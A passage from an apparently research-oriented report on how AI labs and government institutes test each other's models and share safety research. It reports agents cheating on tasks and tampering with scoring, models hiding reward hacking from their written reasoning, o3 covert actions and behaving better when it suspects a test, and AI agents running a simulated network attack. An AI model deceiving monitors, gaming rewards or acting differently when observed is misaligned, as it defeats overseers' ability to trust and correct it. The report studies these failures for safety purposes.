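The exercise also exposed faults in the tests. OpenAI's automatic grader for the jailbreak answers made more mistakes on Claude than on OpenAI's models. In one case, a landlord asked how to keep out babies, old people and disabled people without admitting it. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which explained lawful ways to screen tenants and told the landlord to apply them equally. After reading many such cases, OpenAI concluded that grader errors accounted for most of Claude's apparent deficit.

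Even a fairly accurate grader can make two equally safe models appear different. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time, and the grader catches every failure but also marks 5% of the safe answers as failures. The measured failure rate is then 6.9%. A rival model with the same true rate, but a style that suits the grader, might score close to 2%.

Another test was biased in the opposite direction. OpenAI's staff had found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking OpenAI's models, then replayed them against Claude, so the prompts targeted weaknesses that Claude might not have. In one scenario, models were told to speak only in poems, and a user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. All the models dropped the verse and gave plain medical advice. This was the right response, but it was scored as a failure.

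OpenAI acknowledged that it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's, that it had barely adapted its tests, and that readers shouldn't draw sweeping conclusions from them. It tested what models would do in deliberately difficult situations, so its results don't show how often they misbehave with customers. Anthropic's results have a similar limit because they too came from simulated settings with some safeguards off. The results were also becoming outdated when they were published, because OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.

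OpenAI wanted more standard software to make "future iterations" easier. Since then, testing a competitor's models has required less cooperation. Anthropic published Petri, a free program in which AI agents create test situations for other models, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog* records that a January 2026 update added 70 scenarios, comparisons of newer models, and measures to stop models from recognising that they are being tested. Any lab can now run the same tests on any model it can buy access to, but it still needs the owner's agreement to test an unreleased model or to have safeguards relaxed.

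### The Zero Energy result

Government testers now do much of what the 2025 exchange attempted. UK AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model attempts a complete attack. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but a later one, Zero Energy, did not. UK AISI built Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

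The models started on an attacker's computer with a network connection and no password. They had to obtain a hash of the research division's administrator password, which would give them control of the division's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence, because 0.78^12 is about 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours against 42.6.

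*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a setup error in the network. A misconfigured router let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, the intended first stage of the attack.

So the result doesn't show that the models could have completed the route UK AISI intended. If Sol had the same opening and still failed, the error alone wasn't enough to make the range easy. But if several labs had used Zero Energy, the error would have inflated all their scores in the same way. Rankings might still be right despite a shared error like this, but a claim that a model can defeat a hardened network might not be. More users would also have had more chances to notice the mistake.

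UK AISI lists other reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, which was smaller and tidier than a real company's. One of the Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. On the other hand, better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have made the attacks stronger.

So far the published results cover only OpenAI's models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test other labs' models. Until AISI tests them, the range can show that OpenAI's models have improved, but not whether Anthropic's or Google's are ahead.

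UK AISI and CAISI also test models together. In July they found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. People would probably have doubted that finding if Moonshot's American competitors had published it.

### Why rankings disagree

A tester that compares several labs' models can answer questions that no lab can answer by testing only its own. In spring 2026 UK AISI gave its hardest set of cyber tasks to GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had average success rates of 71.4% and 68.6%. The results suggested that the recent gains were not limited to a single family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That mattered for policy because Anthropic was still withholding Mythos from general release. Anthropic's own tests couldn't have shown how soon a competitor would catch up.

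Small samples make fine distinctions unreliable, though. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that on an older range, The Last Ones, an early version of Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and a later one in 6 of 10. If both versions had the same 45% chance of success, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December, compares more companies. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Each model goes through 25 scenarios, with repeated runs.

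| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. The differences near the top are less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's position depends on the benchmark. Its newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

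UK AISI had published its own cheating rates in July, and Anthropic's were lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of cyber tests and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). OpenAI may have improved its models between July and December, or models may cheat at different rates on hacking tasks than on office work. We can't tell which from these numbers, but we could by testing the same models on both sets of tasks.

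The instructions also affect the results. When Kouremetis added a strict warning with a list of forbidden behaviours, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it rose in four models. Two labs could therefore run identical tasks and report very different results because their instructions differed by one paragraph.

The 2024 test of o1 shows how the choice of questions can reverse a ranking. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, used 40 public cyber challenges. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British institute had 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and reported results for those at "apprentice" level. o1 solved 36% of the apprentice-level challenges, against 46% for the best comparison model. On the American set, ten percentage points is only four challenges, and NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin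 of error. This version of o1 also had trouble using software tools, so both institutes had to adjust their testing programs to help it.

Computing budgets have a similar effect. UK AISI found that letting agents use more compute changes their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the field appears to be advancing. If a lab gives its own model a week and a competitor's model an hour, its report that its own model did better could be accurate but misleading.

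Labs could remove much of this confusion without sharing any questions if they published their instructions, tools, time limits and number of runs, and agreed on what counts as cheating. Shared software helps because it records most of these settings automatically.

### Who should run the tests?

| | Labs test each other | A common non-profit | A government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Competitors want to find faults, but each knows its own turn is coming | Depends on who pays and who controls access | Has nothing to sell, but answers to politicians |
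| Secrecy | Poor for unreleased models | Good, if contracts bind its staff | Best for weapons knowledge; may hide results from the public |
| Cost | Low at first, since labs already have tests | Members or donors pay for permanent staff | Taxpayers pay |
| Speed | Quick to start if both sides are willing | Slow to set up, then quick | Depends on how early labs grant access |

Competing labs know the most about how models fail, and they think of different things to look for. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests partly because some covered subjects outside OpenAI's usual work, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". But a lab would be reckless to show its main competitor a model months before launch. The 2025 exchange avoided this by using public models, so any fault it found was already in a model that customers were using.

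Mutual testing also becomes unwieldy as the group grows. If six labs all tested each other, they would have to arrange 30 evaluations for each round of models, while a common tester would need only six. The 30 evaluations would produce more varied results, but few labs can spare the staff to test five competitors' models.

A non-profit could serve all the labs while keeping each lab's secrets from the others. METR already does something like this. It has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and OpenAI's method for testing its gpt-oss models, and has published its approach to protecting confidential information. But a non-profit funded by members' fees may hesitate to embarrass its members, and one funded by donations still needs the labs' permission to see an unreleased model.

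This problem is more obvious with commercial testers. Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Such companies can still do useful work. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). But a lab that chooses and pays its own tester could stop hiring one that keeps finding problems.

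Governments can bring in people whom a lab or charity can't hire. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health helped the American institute test o1. The British institute has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and by the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

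UK AISI's access is still short. It had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model the following week, and the Zero Energy results came out on 1 December. Four days is enough to do a dozen parallel runs on a finished range, but it leaves little time to discover a misconfigured router or for the lab to fix problems the tests reveal. The arrangement is voluntary, so the institute can't demand more time.

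The best choice therefore depends on how dangerous the test is. Governments are best placed to hold biological questions and advanced cyber ranges, because they already handle such secrets and don't compete with the labs. A non-profit could maintain the common software, the human baselines and the tests of everyday faults such as cheating and sycophancy, for which publishing everything except the questions does little harm. Labs could still swap new kinds of test occasionally, as they did in 2025. They would also keep testing their own models throughout training, because no outside body could keep up with every version.

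## Which safety and interpretability research can be done jointly?

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without explaining how they had trained them. Safety research often needs more access, because finding out why a model misbehaves and how to change it may require studying its internal activity or knowing how its owner trained it. But some safety research consists mostly of argument, and competitors can write that together without sharing model internals or training methods.

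### What a collaborator has to see

| Kind of research | What a collaborator has to see | Example | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and definitions | Arguments and published results | A joint paper on keeping models' written reasoning readable | Anyone |
| Methods tested on open-weight models | Code, data and a model that anyone can download | A toy experiment on what makes a model hide its cheating | Anyone with a few chips |
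| Findings about a closed model | The owner's results, and sometimes records of what the model did | OpenAI's study of cheating by its o3-mini model | The owner, while others can check only parts |
| Changes to a lab's own training | Training runs, reward rules and unfinished models | A test of OpenAI's training against deception | The owner and a few outsiders under contract |

Most of these examples concern a model's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. Researchers have studied it at every level of secrecy, so it shows how sharing gets harder as the work becomes more secret.

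Anyone can repeat the toy experiment in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*. Junior researchers on a mentoring programme trained language models in simple artificial environments and penalised some property of the models' final answers. The same property then disappeared from the models' reasoning. For example, a model that lost points for admitting in its answer that it had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.

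OpenAI's study is harder to check. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older model, read o3-mini's reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. This caught far more cheating than monitoring only the model's actions and answers. When the researchers trained a model against such a monitor for long enough, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Other labs could use the result immediately, but they couldn't rerun the study on o3-mini because OpenAI doesn't show customers the model's full reasoning.

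A lab can make its findings easier to check by including an open model. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added hints to questions and counted how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Outsiders can download R1 and repeat that half of the experiment.

### A joint paper on readable reasoning

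The best-known joint work by researchers at competing labs is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a short position paper. Of its 41 authors, 24 worked for members of the Frontier Model Forum: eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Amazon and Meta. Microsoft was the only member without an author. Six more authors worked at UK AISI, and the rest at universities, non-profits and smaller companies. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything.

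The argument rests on a limit of the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers, so a long series of dependent steps doesn't fit into one pass. The model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On hard enough tasks, some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the text, which people can read by default. A second AI system can then monitor the text for signs of bad intentions.

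"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" acknowledges several limits to monitoring a model's written reasoning. The visible part may look harmless while the rest stays hidden, some dangerous acts may need little reasoning, and future models may learn to disguise theirs. Labs could also lose the ability to monitor reasoning through their own choices. Heavy reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from ordinary English, rewards for reasoning that looks good might make it less honest, and new designs might let models reason in internal numbers instead of words.

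Korbak and colleagues make three requests of developers:

1. Develop standard evaluations of how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning.
2. Publish the results, with methods and limitations, in the safety documents that accompany each model.
3. Consider the scores when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. A lab might go back to an earlier version if the reasoning became harder to read, or explain in writing why it had adopted a design without readable reasoning.

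These requests suit companies that don't trust each other, because each lab can run the common evaluation on its own models and publish only the score. That keeps the reasoning away from anyone who might use it to distill the model. The paper makes no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. It warns that embarrassing passages could tempt companies to train models to produce safer-looking text.

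Some of this happened quickly. In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offered a prompt that lets any capable language model score another model's reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, then recommended research, measurement standards and the use of monitorability as "a key metric in development and deployment decisions", which is close to what the 41 authors had asked for.

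It's less clear that the paper changed what labs build. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a press report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If the report is right, this is the kind of design choice that the paper, which has six OpenAI authors, called on labs to weigh and document. The report doesn't show that Astra's reasoning is unreadable, or that OpenAI ignored the question.

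Measurement has also lagged behind the models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its reasoning shows, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't yet exist. A shared test finished a few months earlier would have revealed this ability.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) refines the definitions by dividing failures of monitoring into three levels: the reasoning lacks the necessary information, it contains the information in a form nobody can easily understand, or it is clear and the monitor still gets the answer wrong. A lab whose monitor is failing can use these levels to decide whether to improve the monitor or the model. The paper also reports that training a model specifically to keep its reasoning monitorable works in several settings, but it leaves open whether the gains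 survive further training. It acknowledges that recent models' growing ability to work without written reasoning casts doubt on the whole approach.

### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers hope to depend less on what a model writes. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can name.

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B, the list has 3,584 entries. An entry rarely means anything on its own, because the model stores far more concepts than the list has entries and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a dictionary of thousands or millions.

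Call the activation *x*. The autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature *i* is present:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is a pattern that the autoencoder looks for, and *b*ᵢ sets how close a match it needs. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up each feature's direction *d*ᵢ (scaled to length 1) in proportion to its strength, plus a constant *c*:

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

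Researchers train it on a very large number of activations to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term measures how badly the rebuilt activation matches the original, and the second penalises using many strong features. If λ is 0.1, a description with an error of 2 and a total feature strength of 30 has a loss of 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5. A rougher description with an error of 3 and a strength of 10 has a loss of 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4, so training favours the rougher, simpler one. This pressure towards simplicity tends to make the features understandable.

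To name a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, then test the name by changing the feature's strength while the model runs. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased its strength far beyond its normal range, Claude began generating claims that it was the bridge.

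None of this works with black-box access. The autoencoder needs activations, which exist only inside the computers that run the model, and the test requires changing an activation partway through the computation. A researcher therefore needs either the weights or a connection that lets them read and change activations on the owner's machines.

Labs can easily share the method, but a dictionary trained on one model doesn't work on another because each model arranges its concepts differently. Even if Anthropic explained exactly how it found the bridge feature, Google would still have to build its own dictionary for Gemini. Labs can therefore pool useful general knowledge while revealing little about their models.

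### Tools for open models

Two competing labs have released interpretability tools that anyone can use. In July 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Making them took about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B, and the team stored more than 20 petabytes of activations. Few universities have the computing power and storage to do that. In December 2025 Google released a second version, which covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion weights.

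In May 2025, Anthropic released a library for circuit tracing, which participants in its fellows programme built with the research group Decode Research. The library produces a graph of how features in earlier layers contribute to features in later layers and finally to the model's next word. The first release worked on small versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For Gemma, it used components from Gemma Scope.

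Researchers supported by Anthropic built a tool for a competitor's model from that competitor's own components, and the two companies didn't need a contract. Joint research on open-weight models often happens this way. Nobody has to trust a partner's results, because everyone can run the same code on the same weights.

Openness also helps when a method performs poorly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and that the team would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Other groups could consider that result before spending months on the same idea.

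### The AI Safety Fund

The labs also jointly fund research by outsiders. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors, who together with the labs contributed more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum began managing the fund in 2025, after the institute that ran it closed. Late that year, the Forum announced 11 grants totaling about $5 million for work on subjects including biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI agents.

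The fund is this section's clearest example of pooling in the strict sense, because competitors contribute to it and none of them owns the results. It also costs them little, since its $10 million is about 2% of the earlier estimate for training GPT-6 Astra, and the companies paid only part of it.

A grant doesn't include access to a closed model's weights, so such a fund will mostly support ideas, evaluations and work on open models, unless a lab separately agrees to give the researchers access. Grants can also pay for computing time, which academics often lack. The Forum could make the fund more valuable with little effort by having members tell applicants which failures they see in their own models and can't explain.

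### Do fixes for small models work on large ones?

Joint work on open models would be worth much less if its results didn't apply to frontier models. The best recent evidence on whether they do apply is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

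The agents worked on open models with two to seven billion weights. They proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a benchmark closes half the gap. For each failure, the researchers took the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them doesn't improve. This forced the agents to look for broad fixes. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

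For each failure, the selected method also worked on a larger model, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original. That is encouraging, but these larger models had at most about 33 billion weights, and a frontier model with a trillion weights would be 30 times bigger. The researchers also didn't check whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which frontier models go through.

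A second experiment used a model much closer to a real product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on it and raised its score on a simulated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet searched from scratch on the large model, so the experiment didn't test whether fixes found on small models carry over. The early version had also already received some alignment-related training, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

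The procedure for finding fixes therefore carried over best. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so OpenAI or Google could run the same search on its own unfinished models and keep the results private. Labs could jointly maintain the search software and benchmarks while each keeps its own fixes.

Benchmarks may be scarcer than methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and their best methods beat the best proposals from 28 human researchers, who earned $150 an hour. The comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods for each failure while the humans couldn't revise their ideas. Still, if agents can supply methods this cheaply, labs will mostly lack good measurements of failures that nobody has yet described. Some of these failures will appear first in one lab's most advanced model, where outsiders can't see them. That lab could help the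 others by writing a test for the failure, without explaining how the model came to have it.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google published a useful finding about training in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them in its reasoning, and it mostly learned not to mention them.

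The figures come from a short passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks it didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model kept silent about would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. (The 61% drop is bigger because it counts words.)

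Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the system that set the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the faulty one. Both runs were small, and Google analysed the faulty one after the fact instead of designing an experiment, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

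The result agrees with a March 2025 OpenAI paper in which Baker and colleagues warned against training a model's reasoning to look good. Google's account adds evidence from a second company and shows that a lab can make this mistake by accident. Other labs now have a reason to check their training software for the same fault.

Google disclosed very little. A competitor learns that the company penalises shortcuts during training, which it could have guessed, and that a grader once received text it shouldn't have. The published passage doesn't give the tasks, the wording of the penalty or the size of the model, and the run wasn't part of any production model. A lab can therefore publish a useful warning about a training method without disclosing most of the method.

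### Working inside another lab's training

To go further, a collaborator would have to see the training itself. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI models, did this in 2025, when it worked with OpenAI to test a training method meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, but the training also made models more likely to notice that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

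Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a deeper arrangement in November. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and follow models through training, evaluation and internal use. Among other things, they will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control. OpenAI limited their access but agreed to let them describe the limits publicly.

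OpenAI could hardly host six people from Anthropic in the same way, because they would see its reward rules and unfinished models every day and take that knowledge back to Anthropic. Apollo doesn't train competing frontier models, so it has much less use for what it learns. If its contracts allow, it could also share general lessons from one lab with another, such as which kinds of reward tend to produce deception.

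Employees of competing labs can work together on the theory of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, has authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces a mathematical framework to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a given trait more common in a model. Each lab can apply the framework to its own training logs. Like the 2025 paper on readable reasoning, it includes a disclaimer separating its broader judgements from the views of the participating companies.

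Researchers can also recreate a private observation on a small scale and share the result. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that increasingly remarked during training on being tested for alignment. The researchers built and released a simple artificial environment in which the model, as training went on, gave more weight to hints about what would earn a reward than to direct instructions. Others can look for the same shift in their own models, though they have to trust the paper's account of the original observation.

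### When safety research improves the product

A lab may refuse to share safety research because sharing it would improve a competitor's product. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose history supports this worry more than people tend to remember.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback together and published it in 2017. They wanted a way to give an AI system goals that are hard to write down. People repeatedly picked the better of two short video clips, and a program learned to predict their choices and rewarded the system accordingly. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

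In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method. Joint safety research by two competing labs thus contributed to a highly successful consumer product that OpenAI alone launched.

Interpretability research can have similar effects. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that spot a repeated pattern and continue it. Later that year, academics designing an alternative to the transformer used tasks based on induction heads to find out what their design lacked.

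Plenty of safety research has no obvious commercial use. Google's discovery about the penalty won't make a chatbot more helpful, and neither will a standard definition of monitorability. Also, if every member of a pool receives the same improvement, their ranking won't necessarily change. That won't satisfy a lab that could have kept its invention to itself, but it may receive five methods in return for the one it contributes.

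Labs adopted training on human feedback quickly because it helped sell products, and they would probably have developed it without any agreement. A pool is most useful for methods that make models safer but earn nothing, because each company is tempted to leave that work to the others. Members could therefore exclude the methods most likely to improve products and still share most of the work they would otherwise neglect.

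None of these replies addresses the worry that better methods will speed up the development of dangerous AI in general. Equal gains for all members make this acceleration worse. Bucknall and colleagues note that this may be a reason not to pursue some research, even alone. The objection then applies to the research itself, so a lab that takes it seriously should also apply it to its own unpublished projects.

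### Findings that stay private

The other objection is that labs will share their harmless findings and keep the valuable ones. Outsiders can't count unpublished papers, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and introduced a six-month delay for work it considered strategic. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company had held back a paper comparing Gemini unfavourably with competitors. A person close to DeepMind said the company did not block papers on security weaknesses.

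Selective publication slows researchers down and also misleads them. Suppose 20 teams each test a safety method that doesn't work, using the common standard that a useless method passes 5% of the time. The chance that at least one team sees a success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only successes are published, other labs may adopt the method because of one lucky result, unaware that 19 other teams found it didn't work.

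The labs publish a lot, including results that embarrass them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all described ways that reading a model's reasoning can fail, although each relies on it. But outsiders can't tell how typical these papers are, and a company may disclose only the problems it has solved.

Sharing results privately before publication would help with some of this. A safety team could send a two-page summary of a result like Google's to its counterparts at the other labs as soon as it trusted the result, months before the full report. Managers would probably approve this more readily than a public post, because it wouldn't produce headlines. The Forum's members already have an agreement that lets them use shared information for safety research.

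Such a channel would exclude academics and small organisations, including those funded by the AI Safety Fund, and they are often the ones who find mistakes. A lab already working on the same idea might also later be accused of copying it. It could protect itself by recording a dated description of its own work before opening a competitor's summary.

The greater danger is that private exchange would replace publication. Labs could prevent this by agreeing on a deadline for publishing, as security researchers do. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A similar rule for safety findings, with exceptions for results that would mainly help attackers, would give members early access and then let everyone else check the work.

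## How much can an outsider learn about a model without receiving its weights?

Competitors can't check much of what a lab reports about its closed models because they can't examine those models. They could do so without the weights if the lab gave them partial access, which can range from ordinary queries to working on site at the company. More access lets an outsider answer harder questions, but it also reveals more about the model. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system.

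### Six levels of access

| Access | Safety question it can answer | What it gives away | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Can a user provoke the released product into misbehaving? | Answers, which a rival could use for distillation | Any customer |
| Queries with safeguards removed | What could the model do for someone who got past the filters? | Dangerous answers | UK AISI; OpenAI and Anthropic, in part, for their 2025 exchange |
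| Fine-tuning through an interface | Can a little extra training bring back a hidden ability? | An altered model, which stays on the lab's computers | Customers, for some models |
| Raw written reasoning | Did the model mean to deceive, or suspect a test? | The best material for distillation | METR and Apollo Research, for some models |
| Internal activity | Does the model suspect or plan something it doesn't write down? | Details of the design and, in bulk, the weights themselves | Mostly the lab's own staff |
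| Inspection on the premises | Do the lab's training and safeguards match its description of them? | Whatever the visitor remembers | A few evaluators under contract, such as Apollo's team at OpenAI |

Ordinary queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, however many an auditor runs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave this as one reason auditors need more than queries. They also pointed out that an auditor who sees only a model's answers can't study the model separately from the filters around it. At the time, they knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone much beyond queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* still treats queries as the minimum for any audit, because they show how the system actually behaves.

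With the filters off, a tester can measure what a criminal might get from the model. Labs grant this access voluntarily and to very few testers. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, the company allowed only one non-American body, UK AISI, to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

Fine-tuning tests whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The tester supplies the examples and the lab trains the model on its own computers, so the weights stay at the lab. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI already offered customers this service for GPT-3.5. The lab mainly has to control the altered model, which it can delete after the test.

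### Models that notice the test

The case for deeper access has strengthened because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages of reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer couldn't run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's raw reasoning.

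Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough, either. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written suspicion of a test 0.8% of the time and unwritten suspicion, visible only in internal activity, 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same controls as a lab's own testers. Apollo does these evaluations and would benefit from such a rule, but much of its evidence comes from the labs.

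Internal activity can also help rule out a problem. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to match.

The danger for the lab is that activations can reveal weights. Suppose one step in a model multiplies a list of *d* numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to give *y* = *Wx*. A tester who records *d* independent inputs and their outputs can arrange them in two tables, *X* and *Y*, and calculate

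*W* = *YX*⁻¹

In Gemma 2 9B, *d* is 3,584 for many of these steps, so exact readings from one long prompt could be enough to recover a whole table. A lab can prevent this by exposing only a few points in the network, rounding the numbers, or running the tester's analysis itself and returning a score. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes when a lab thinks an auditor's request would reveal too much.

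### How a secure enclave works

Testers have secrets too, such as their unpublished questions. A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the company hosting the machine can't read it. Outsiders can also verify which program the enclave is running.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows.

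1. The lab and the tester agree on a test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. The renter can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software. The processor signs the list with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. The signed list also includes a random number chosen by whoever is checking, so nobody can pass off an old list as a new one.
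4. The lab uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads its questions and the code that scores the answers. The data travels through encrypted channels that end inside the enclave.
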